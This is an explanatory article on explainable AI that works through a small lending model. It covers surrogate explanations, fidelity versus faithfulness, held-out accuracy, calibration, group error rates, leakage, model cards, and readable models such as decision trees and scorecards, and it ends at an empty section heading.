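# Explainable AI: relating a model's predictions to its training data and tracing its decisions through rules and features

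## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Such models help to evaluate loan applications, estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again and suggest medical diagnoses. The people who may want reasons for an output include a developer looking for a fault, an auditor checking for discrimination, a judge deciding how much weight to give a score, and the person being scored. They want different things from an explanation, which is a large part of why the subject gets confusing.

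DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme called XAI in May 2017. By the definition that Gunning and Aha (2019) give in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an explainable system gives its user the reasons for an output, shows what it does well and badly, and lets the user anticipate what it will do next. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it cared about the person using the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on its recommendation.

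The term "Explainable AI (XAI)" predates DARPA's programme. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, used it for a feature of a US Army training game that let the player click on a simulated soldier after a mission and ask about the platoon's behavior. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, cites that paper among earlier work on explanation. Many of the early systems reasoned over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a record of their steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. Machine learning worked much better but didn't provide such a record, so DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success.

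### A small lending model

A machine-learning model is built from examples. Suppose a lender has records of past loans, each listing facts about the borrower, such as income, and whether the borrower repaid. Each fact about the borrower is a feature, and the records the lender uses to build the model are its training data. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the recorded outcomes about as well as the algorithm can make them. Nobody at the lender has to write a rule about missed payments; if the finished model contains one, it came from patterns in old loans. A careful lender also keeps some records, called held-out data, out of training to test the model.

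A lender's model might score applicants on three features: whether they have missed a payment, whether their income is high, and whether their credit history is long or short. The lender approves applicants who score 60 or more.

| Missed payment? | Other feature that counts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Long credit history | 80 | Approve |
| No | Short credit history | 60 | Approve |
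| Yes | High income | 50 | Refuse |
| Yes | Lower income | 20 | Refuse |

An applicant with a missed payment, a high income and a short credit history scores 50, and the lender refuses her. Asking why a score is 50 usually means asking why it is 50 and not some other number, so it helps to compare her with a reference applicant. The reference applicant has no missed payment, a lower income and a long credit history, and scores 30 points higher, at 80.

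The score and the refusal are different outputs, though people often confuse them. The model produces the score of 50, but the refusal also depends on the cutoff of 60, which the lender may have chosen for business reasons unrelated to the training data. A good explanation of the score can therefore be a poor explanation of the refusal, and vice versa.

Real lending models can be far larger than this. A tiny one is useful because anybody can read its rules and check an explanation method's output about the refusal against them.

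### Black boxes, and two ways of dealing with them

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. They pass numbers through many layers of simple units, and individual parameters mean little to a reader. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is a black box because its owner keeps its workings private.

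A model can also be both secret and complex, in which case disclosing it may not help much. The textbook chapter *Explainability* makes this point about tools like COMPAS, arguing that even with full access, it is not obvious that anyone could easily audit a model with thousands or millions of parameters.

One response is to replace the black box with an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. The lending table is one example. *Explainability* describes another, a scorecard that researchers trained on the same kind of data that COMPAS uses. It predicts re-arrest about as accurately as the commercial tools, using three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanor. A 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanor, gets one point, too few for the scorecard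 to predict another arrest. A judge can check that by hand and can see that race and sex play no direct part. But the scorecard doesn't show why its age boundaries fall at 24 and 40. Understanding that takes some knowledge of the data and the training algorithm.

The other response is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Many of these methods don't examine the model's internals. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that it is often enough to submit chosen inputs and observe the outputs. A common approach is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, on many input-output pairs so that it imitates the black box.

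Suppose the lender hides its table but lets an outsider submit test cases. Three features with two values each make eight possible applicants, so the outsider could recover every score with eight queries. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. Even if each had only two values, there would be over 10<sup>39</sup> possible defendants, and the outsider could test only a minute fraction of them. A surrogate built by querying a large model therefore relies on a sample and on a guess about the untested cases.

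Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, and a local explanation typically describes a single decision. For the lender, the full table is the global explanation, while "missed payment, high income, therefore 50" is a local one. An interpretable model provides both, since anyone can trace a case through it. The difference matters more with a black box, because a true statement about the model overall can be false about a given person. Income affects scores in the lending model, so a global summary would list it. But the reference applicant's lower income does not reduce their score, because the model uses income only for people who have missed a payment.

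### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Three words do most of the work in judging models and their explanations, and in ordinary speech they are close to synonyms.

- **Accuracy** is how often the model's outputs match the true outcomes.
- **Fidelity** is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates.
- **Faithfulness** is whether an explanation correctly represents what the model does or how it does it.

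A model's accuracy is how well its predictions match the world, so a model can be wrong about most borrowers even when an explanation describes its workings perfectly. For this reason, Phillips and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy". They add that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

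Fidelity and faithfulness are harder to tell apart. Suppose someone summarizes the lender's model as "refuse anyone with a missed payment and approve everyone else". This rule reproduces every decision in the table, so it has perfect fidelity as a surrogate for the decisions. It correctly describes whom the lender refuses, but it is not a faithful description of how the model arrives at its scores, because it leaves out income and credit history.

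Rudin gives a more troubling example. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses only race could match such a model's predictions fairly well. A defendant would then hear "the model predicts you will be arrested because you are black", which would be false as an account of the computation however well the outputs agreed. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Even if ProPublica's inference was wrong, COMPAS could still treat racial groups unequally.

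A surrogate with imperfect fidelity sometimes explains an output that the black box never gave. If the two agree 90% of the time, this happens in one explanation out of ten, and the person reading an explanation may have no way to tell whether theirs is affected. Rudin would call these "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Most of the field still calls them explanations, so it is safer not to assume that any given explanation is faithful without evidence.

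NIST's four principles ask for faithfulness along with other things. In the wording of Phillips and colleagues, an explainable system:

- supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes ("explanation");
- gives explanations that the intended audience can understand ("meaningful");
- gives explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output ("explanation accuracy");
- operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output ("knowledge limits").

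*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states that neither its "explanation" principle nor its "meaningful" principle requires an explanation to be correct, so a system could satisfy both with a clear falsehood. The paper also predicts that clarity and correctness will conflict. A full technical account of a large model may be correct but useless to a loan applicant, while an explanation the applicant can follow will leave things out.

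### Four questions that look like one

When the refused applicant asks "why?", she could mean any of four questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for the others.

She might be asking how often the model is right. The lending table shows that a missed payment and a high income give a score of 50, but not whether people who score 50 tend to default. To find that out, the lender needs past cases with known outcomes, preferably held-out ones, and the answer will be a figure about many borrowers. The model's accuracy is relevant to whether the lender should use it at all, but quoting that figure in response to her complaint doesn't explain how the model reached her score.

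She may instead want to know which rule or features produced this output, which she can read directly from the table. A black box has no readable rule, so many methods offer a feature attribution, a list of numbers that divides an output, or a change in it, among the features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write the model's output for a case *x* as *f*(*x*) and the score of feature *i* as *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. The lending model would have three such scores for each applicant. There may be more than one correct list. *Explainability* warns that several partial explanations of the same prediction can all be correct while conveying different information.

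The question of which training examples shaped the output is about other people's loans. Perhaps the model marks down missed payments so heavily because of a cluster of old defaults, and perhaps a clerk recorded some of those wrongly. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues example *j* gets a score *ψ<sub>j</sub>*(*x*), so the applicant's 50 would come with one number for every past loan in the training data. The two kinds of attribution are easy to confuse because they share much of their mathematics, which is the paper's main argument. What differs is the thing that varies. A feature method may change the facts about the applicant and leave the trained model alone, whereas a training-data method may remove an old loan, train the model again and see whether her score moves. (There is a further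 kind, component attribution, which scores the internal parts of a network.)

Finally, she may be asking whether the decision was justified. *Explainability* defines a justification as an after-the-fact narrative showing how a decision is consistent with a set of rules, so that others can review it. Judges write such narratives, and two of them can support opposite decisions on the same facts, so a justification is different from a description of how a model computes its output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model may not show whether the decision was justified, or may give evidence against the lender. If the missed payment was the bank's own clerical error, "you scored 50 because of a missed payment" accurately explains the score but is a bad reason to refuse her. Whether the law entitles her to reasons is a separate question.

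IBM's popular account of the field, *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026), divides XAI techniques into "prediction accuracy", "traceability" and "decision understanding", the last of which means educating the staff who work with the AI. For prediction accuracy, IBM describes running simulations and comparing XAI output with the results in the training data. It names LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, as the most popular technique for this. Its example of traceability is DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced to score features by comparing each neuron's activation with a reference level. According to IBM, DeepLIFT shows a traceable link between activated neurons and the dependencies between them.

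Taken at face value, LIME helps establish how often a model is right, and DeepLIFT lets a person follow an output back through the network. The later sections on each method test these claims against what the methods compute.

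## Reporting how accurate a model is against its training data

The lender has to test its model on old loans to find out how often it is right. But it also used old loans to build the model, and a model that does well on the loans it was built from may do much worse on new applicants.

### Splitting the data

A flexible enough model can memorize every past borrower and predict all their outcomes correctly without learning anything useful about new ones. So the lender splits its records before training. It might train on 9,000 loans, hold out 1,000, and calculate the model's accuracy on both. If the model is right on 87% of the training loans and 85% of the held-out loans, most of the patterns it learned also hold for new borrowers. If the figures are 99% and 70%, the model has overfitted, meaning it relies on quirks of particular borrowers that don't recur. A small gap doesn't make a model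 good, since one that gets 60% on both sets is still poor, so the held-out accuracy is the figure to report.

Held-out accuracy also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose a model. If the developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one that does best on the held-out loans, some of that version's lead will be luck. Developers usually address this by splitting the data into three sets, with training data for fitting, validation data for choosing among versions, and test data used only at the end. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) split 1,345,310 loans from the US company Lending Club by year, using loans from 2007 to 2016 for training, those from 2017 for validation and those from 2018 for testing.

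Splitting the loans by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because a lender always has to predict future outcomes. A random split puts loans from the same months in both the training and test data, so the model can benefit from information about conditions in those months that wouldn't be available in practice. *TabReD* (2024) compared the two kinds of split and found signs that gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Tiwari used, do relatively better on random splits, possibly for this reason.

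Medical researchers often also want external validation, which means testing a model on people from a different place, period or setting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

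### Breaking the errors down

Suppose the lender runs its model on 100 held-out loans. Borrowers repaid 80 of them and defaulted on 20. A confusion table sorts the loans by decision and outcome.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| Model refuses | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model is right on 72 + 13 = 85 of the 100 loans, only 5 more than if it approved everybody. Its 15 errors consist of refusing 8 of the 80 good borrowers (10%) and approving 7 of the 20 who default (35%). A refused applicant may care more that 8 of the 21 people the model refuses (38%) would have repaid.

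The lender knows outcomes only for people it lent to, and no calculation from this table can supply the missing ones. If the lender has always refused people with a missed payment, its records hold almost no evidence about whether they would have repaid.

Tiwari's results show how misleading accuracy alone can be. On the 56,311 loans from 2018, the model flagged 22,091 as likely defaults. Borrowers defaulted on 5,749 of these and repaid the other 16,342, and the model missed a further 3,118 defaults. Its accuracy was 65.4%. Predicting that everybody repays would have been right 84% of the time but caught no defaults, whereas the model caught 65% of them. Because the model wrongly flags about 2.8 good borrowers for each default it catches, it beats approving everybody if a default costs the lender more than about 2.8 times as much as turning away a good borrower.

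Van Calster and colleagues think the cutoff for a decision should be based on consequences like these. With ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery at a 10% probability of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. At cutoffs like that, a model with the wrong probabilities can have higher expected accuracy than one with the right probabilities, so Van Calster and colleagues leave accuracy out of the measures they consider essential. They recommend a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, a measure of clinical utility that accounts for the consequences of errors, and the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who doesn't. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. ADNEX reached 0.91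 and Tiwari's model 0.71.

### Calibration

The AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank against each other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a doctor following the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery for a woman almost certain to have cancer.

Developers can detect this by checking the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% probability, the event happens about 70% of the time. To test this, a developer sorts held-out cases into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of cases in which the event happened. In the lending example, staff could correctly read a score of 50 as an even chance of repayment only if about half of the held-out borrowers who scored 50 had repaid.

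Tiwari's raw probabilities were badly calibrated. The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps across the bands, was 0.286, or nearly 29 percentage points. Tiwari then fitted a curve that rescales the probabilities without changing their order, and the error fell to 0.059. For one applicant, the estimated chance of default dropped from 90% to 61%.

Even after this repair, the probabilities predicted outcomes only slightly better than the overall default rate did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Tiwari's model scored 0.127, while predicting the actual 2018 default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.133.

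### Errors by group

High overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) examines a classifier that is right 88% of the time on US credit-score data. Among the people it predicts will repay, 91% of white borrowers and 79% of Black borrowers do.

It would be natural to ask the lender to make all such figures equal, but that is usually impossible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reason, an identity from Chouldechova (2017) that holds for any classifier. In lending terms:

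*FPR* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Here *p* is the share of the group that defaults, *FPR* (false-positive rate) is the share of good borrowers the model wrongly flags, *FNR* (false-negative rate) is the share of defaulters it misses, and *PPV* (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who default. Suppose that in both groups A and B, 60% of flagged people default and the model misses 35% of defaulters. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B default, the model must wrongly flag 43% of the good borrowers in A and 19% of those in B.

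The lender could use a different cutoff for each group. In a simulation with these same default rates, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lowered group B's cutoff until both groups had a false-positive rate of about 27%. But two people from different groups with the same score can then get different decisions. An accuracy report by group therefore has to state which error rate it compares, and "equally accurate for both groups" is too vague to check.

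### Leakage

A held-out test can also fail because of leakage, which occurs when the features contain information that nobody will have when the model is in use. Tiwari removed one such feature from the Lending Club data, the amount of the borrower's last payment, because a lender learns it only after making the loan. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of medical models, describes other causes of leakage. Developers may choose features or fill in missing values before splitting the data, or let records from the same patient fall on both sides of the split.

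Leakage can produce very high test scores. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital from billing codes alone and got an AUROC of about 0.97 on held-out patients. The influential codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Hospitals finalize these codes after the patient has left or died, so the model would be no use at the bedside. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted events during a hospital stay and found that 37 used such codes from the same stay.

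The problem extends well beyond medicine. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They also reanalysed several papers on predicting civil wars that had claimed complex models greatly outperform logistic regression, an older statistical method. All of these claims failed because of leakage. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, which is a good reason to ask for the data and code behind an accuracy figure.

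### Drift and unfamiliar cases

A valid test result can become outdated through drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to the outcome. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a model on loans made before 2010 and did not retrain it. Its AUROC averaged 0.608 on loans from 2010 to 2018, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year. Some of that difference may come from the amount of training data rather than its age. Recalibrating the old model each year improved its probabilities but not its ranking of borrowers.

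Changes in a model's inputs don't always make its predictions worse. In Tiwari's data, the share of available credit that borrowers used shifted a lot between the training years and 2018, but the AUROC stayed at 0.71. A lender has to monitor the features as they come in and check accuracy again once it knows who repaid.

A model's average accuracy is poor evidence of how accurate it will be for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. With three features, the lender can count how many past borrowers had the same combination, such as a missed payment, a high income and a short credit history. With dozens of features there may be no exact matches, so developers measure the distance to the nearest training cases or check that each value falls within the usual range. Range checks can miss unusual combinations. For example, the training data might include many high earners and many borrowers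 with missed payments, but hardly anyone who is both.

### Model cards and dataset documentation

Developers who share a model usually put its accuracy figures in a model card, a short document published with it. The template on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, has 39 elements. They cover the model's developers, intended and out-of-scope uses, known biases and limitations, training data and procedure, test data, metrics and results. Dataset cards similarly describe data, including where it came from and who labelled it.

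Many developers leave most of the model card blank. For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people read the cards of 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 68% of the cards gave no information on the training data, 74% gave none on evaluation, and 96% gave none on bias, risks and limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automated tool over 97,940 Hugging Face models and found that the model-card fields were 19.5% complete on average. Developers declared the datasets for only 39% of the models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, but it covers just 100 cards, and fewer than 20% of those discussed interpretability in detail.

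Dataset documentation is uneven too. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.5% of 6,758 datasets had no dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analyzed 7,433 cards and found that 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

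A completed model card can still mislead. Kadasi and colleagues retested the models whose cards reported scores, and about 88% did worse than reported. They accuse the developers of overstating performance, which seems too strong. Most cards didn't identify the test data, so the retest often used different data. A model can do well on one collection of texts and badly on another, so a lower score doesn't prove that the developer overstated. Either way, users may get worse results than the card reports. On 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments, the average F1 score, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.41, while the cards had reported an average of 0.74.

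### Why fidelity is not accuracy

The procedure so far doesn't require an explanation method. LIME can't measure accuracy, although IBM lists it as a technique for determining prediction accuracy. It makes altered copies of a case, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple surrogate to the outputs, without using the true outcomes. IBM also suggests comparing outputs with the results in the training data, which doesn't require LIME and gives the inflated training figure. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes explaining a selection of predictions as "complementary" to held-out accuracy.

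A surrogate's fit measures its fidelity to the model, and for yes/no decisions we can calculate how loosely fidelity constrains accuracy. The lender's model is right on 85 of 100 held-out loans. If a surrogate agrees with it on 90, exactly one of the two is right on each of the 10 disagreements. The surrogate is right on 75 loans if all 10 disagreements fall among the model's correct decisions, and on 95 if they all fall among its 15 mistakes. In general, the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the model's by as much as the rate of disagreement, provided that the model makes at least that many mistakes. If the model's own accuracy is unknown, a fidelity of 90% places no useful limit on the surrogate's accuracy.

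In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested the difference on models that predict quantities. Each experiment used a neural network, a linear model trained on the true values, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. Eshbaugh scored them by R-squared, the share of variation in a target that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

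On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R-squared of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the plain linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. Anyone who wanted a simple formula for insurance costs would therefore have done better with the plain linear model. The size of the surrogate's drop is a little suspicious, though. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same large sample, the surrogate could fall that far behind only if a simple linear correction to the network's outputs would raise the network's own score to about 0.98. Some of the result may therefore be due to the particular data split or training run.

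Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices adds distribution shift, where test cases differ from the training cases. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Homes tested | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
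| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest-income 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest-income 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was about the same for the middle and the richest homes, but the network's error was nearly 80% higher for the richest, where the surrogate became the better predictor. Anyone monitoring only fidelity would have missed this change. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell sharply, although the network predicted almost as well as it did for the middle homes.

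This is a small study by one author, with three datasets (one of them synthetic), networks of at most two hidden layers, and only linear surrogates for the whole model. The surrogate's lead among the richest homes, 0.086, is not much larger than the reported spread of 0.069 in the network's error there. The experiments show that high fidelity can mislead people, but not how often it does in practice. For yes/no decisions, the arithmetic above is enough to show that it can.

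### What explanations add to an accuracy report

Explanations can give a reason to distrust an accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Measuring the effect of this on accuracy required labelled web pages about the same two subjects, on which the classifier was right 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

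*Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model meant to predict who would develop high blood pressure. The researchers followed good practice by testing it on data from a later year, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.870. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) points out that five of the six features ranked most important in the earlier paper's appendix were common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may have been finding patients who already had the condition but whose records didn't yet include the diagnosis.

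The held-out test could not have revealed the leak, because the same drugs appeared in the test data. The ranking revealed it to readers who knew what lisinopril is for, but could not show how much of the 0.870 depended on it. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new figure with the leak removed. To show how much such a correction can matter, they removed mechanical ventilation, which usually begins only after admission to intensive care, from a model predicting which COVID-19 patients would be admitted there. The AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care fell from 49% to 17%.

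## Choosing a model whose rules can be read

The lender can avoid much of the trouble with black boxes by training a model that its staff can read. Several kinds of model qualify, and staff work out a score from an applicant's features slightly differently with each. Most disagreement about these models is over how much accuracy the lender gives up by using one.

### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree tests one condition at a time. Each case starts at the top, follows the branches that match its features, and stops at an endpoint called a leaf, which gives the output. The lending model can be drawn as a tree with four leaves. It first tests whether the applicant has missed a payment, then tests income for those who have and credit history for those who haven't.

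Training algorithms such as CART, the standard method since the 1980s, choose these conditions from data. Suppose the lender trains a tree on 100 loans with the same totals as the held-out loans in the previous section.

| Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high income | 5 | 5 |
| Missed payment, lower income | 3 | 8 |
| No missed payment, high income | 38 | 2 |
| No missed payment, lower income, short history | 5 | 5 |
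| No missed payment, lower income, long history | 29 | 0 |

CART looks for the condition that best separates the people who repaid from the people who defaulted. A common measure is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* repaid, it is

*G* = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is the chance that two loans drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) had different outcomes. It is 0 if all the loans were repaid or all defaulted, and 0.5 if the group is evenly divided.

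For all 100 loans, *G* is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Splitting on missed payments gives a group of 21 borrowers, 8 of whom repaid (*G* = 0.472), and a group of 79, 72 of whom repaid (*G* = 0.162). The average weighted by group size is 0.21 × 0.472 + 0.79 × 0.162 = 0.227. Splitting on income gives 0.313, barely below the original 0.32. Unless splitting on credit history gives a lower average than 0.227, the tree starts with missed payments. The algorithm then repeats the calculation inside each group until the reductions in *G* become too small or the tree reaches a depth limit.

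The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it. This fails when two features matter only in combination. For example, borrowers might default if they have exactly one of two features, with all four combinations equally common. Splitting on either feature alone then leaves two groups in which half the borrowers default. Because neither split improves the predictions, a greedy algorithm may stop or split on something irrelevant. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) found that exact search beat greedy methods on the MONK problems, three artificial datasets with roughly this structure.

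### Searching for the best small tree

Exact search looks for the tree with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the tree gets wrong) + *γ* × (number of leaves)

where *γ* is a penalty that the developer chooses. At *γ* = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than one loan in 100 to be worth adding. Approving everybody takes one leaf and gets 20 loans wrong, for a total of 0.21. A single split on missed payments gets 15 wrong with two leaves, for 0.17. The lender's four-leaf tree makes exactly the same decisions as the single split, so it gets 0.19. The search would therefore discard the income and credit history conditions if the lender only cared about decisions. They matter only to the scores.

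Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical methods save time by ruling out many trees at once. For example, if the search has already found a tree with a total loss of 0.17, it can skip every tree with 17 or more leaves, because the leaf penalty alone would be at least 0.17. Even so, the exact search that Schwartz and colleagues used ran out of memory on the two largest of their 20 datasets.

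The evidence that exact search improves accuracy is mixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites several studies in which exact search added a few percentage points on new data. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that greedy trees did slightly better than trees built with GOSDT, a leading method for optimal sparse trees. The GOSDT trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. GOSDT might still suit a lender that retrains once a year, since staff would have fewer rules to read.

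### Rule lists, scorecards and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. The lending model can be written as one:

1. If the applicant has a missed payment and a high income, the score is 50.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a missed payment, the score is 20.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a long credit history, the score is 80.
4. Otherwise, the score is 60.

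The order of the rules is easy to overlook. The second rule, read alone, gives our applicant a score of 20, which is wrong because the first rule already applies to her. To understand the last rule in a list of thirty, a reader has to remember that the previous twenty-nine didn't apply. Vidal and Ferry describe CORELS, a method that finds the best ordering of a given set of candidate rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

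A scorecard gives points for each feature and compares the total with a cutoff, like the re-arrest scorecard described in the first section. Developers used to set the points by judgment or by rounding the weights of a statistical model. SLIM, another method in Vidal and Ferry's survey, searches for them directly by minimizing

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*y<sub>i</sub>* (*w* · *x<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ 0] + *λ*‖*w*‖<sub>0</sub> + *ε*‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>

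Here *x<sub>i</sub>* lists the features of case *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is +1 or −1 depending on the outcome, and *w* lists the points, which must be whole numbers from a set the developer allows. The first term is the share of training cases that the scorecard gets wrong. The second adds a penalty of *λ* for each feature with nonzero points. The last term is tiny and only breaks ties, so the method chooses points of 1 and 2 over points of 10 and 20.

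Additive models generalize this by giving each feature its own curve:

score = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f<sub>p</sub>*(*x<sub>p</sub>*)

A curve for income might rise steeply at first and then flatten, which a fixed number of points per thousand dollars couldn't express. To read the model, a person looks up each of the applicant's values on its curve and adds the results to the baseline *b*. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds the curves from many small trees that each use a single feature. The trees that use income add up to one income curve, so the model is readable even though it contains thousands of trees. When the outcome is yes or no, the total is usually on a log-odds scale, and a fixed formula converts it to a probability.

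A purely additive model cannot reproduce the lending model exactly, because income is worth 30 points to someone with a missed payment and nothing to anyone else, and a single income curve cannot represent both. If we fit an additive model to the eight possible applicants by least squares, it gives our applicant 37.5 instead of 50. It gives someone with no missed payment, a lower income and a short history 57.5 instead of 60, which changes the lender's approval to a rejection. EBMs can add terms for pairs of features, and two of these (missed payment with income, and missed payment with credit history) would reproduce the table exactly. Each term is a small grid that the reader has to check in addition to the curves.

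### The applicant's path and the reason for her refusal

We can explain a tree's output by listing the conditions that the case met on the way down, which is called its decision path. Our applicant's path is missed payment, then high income, score 50, refused. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) treat such a path as a rule that explains the prediction, as most rule-based explanation methods do. The path is faithful because the model computes the output this way, and it leaves out her credit history, which the model never tested.

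The path still includes more than is needed to explain the refusal, because the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, whatever their income. Mentioning her high income could even mislead her into thinking it counted against her, when it raised her score by 30 points.

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were dropped. Checking a candidate set involves holding its values constant and trying every combination of the rest. With a missed payment held constant, the four remaining combinations score 50, 50, 20 and 20, and all are refused. Without that condition, some applicants are approved, so the missed payment is a sufficient reason for her refusal. It isn't a sufficient reason for her score of 50, which also requires the high income.

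The redundancy in this tree arises because the leaves give scores, while the question is about the decision. The lender could remove it by merging leaves that lead to the same decision. Other trees have redundant conditions that merging can't remove. Suppose a different lender tests income first. If income is high, it refuses people who have missed a payment and approves the rest. If income is lower, it refuses people who have missed a payment or have a short credit history. Someone with a high income and a missed payment gets the path "high income, missed payment, refused", but the missed payment would have led to refusal on either branch. Income is on the path only because the tree tests it first in every case.

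That lender could fix the problem by testing missed payments first. Sometimes no reordering works. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a high income and a long history, or who has both a home and a guarantor. Any tree for this rule has to start with one of the four features. If it starts with income, then an applicant with a high income, a short history, a home and a guarantor has income on their path, although the home and the guarantor are enough. Starting with a different feature creates the same problem for somebody else. So a person who wants the shortest true reason for a decision usually has to calculate it, even when the model is a readable tree. (For black boxes, a method called anchors, covered in the next section, searches for conditions that are nearly sufficient.)

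### How accurate readable models are

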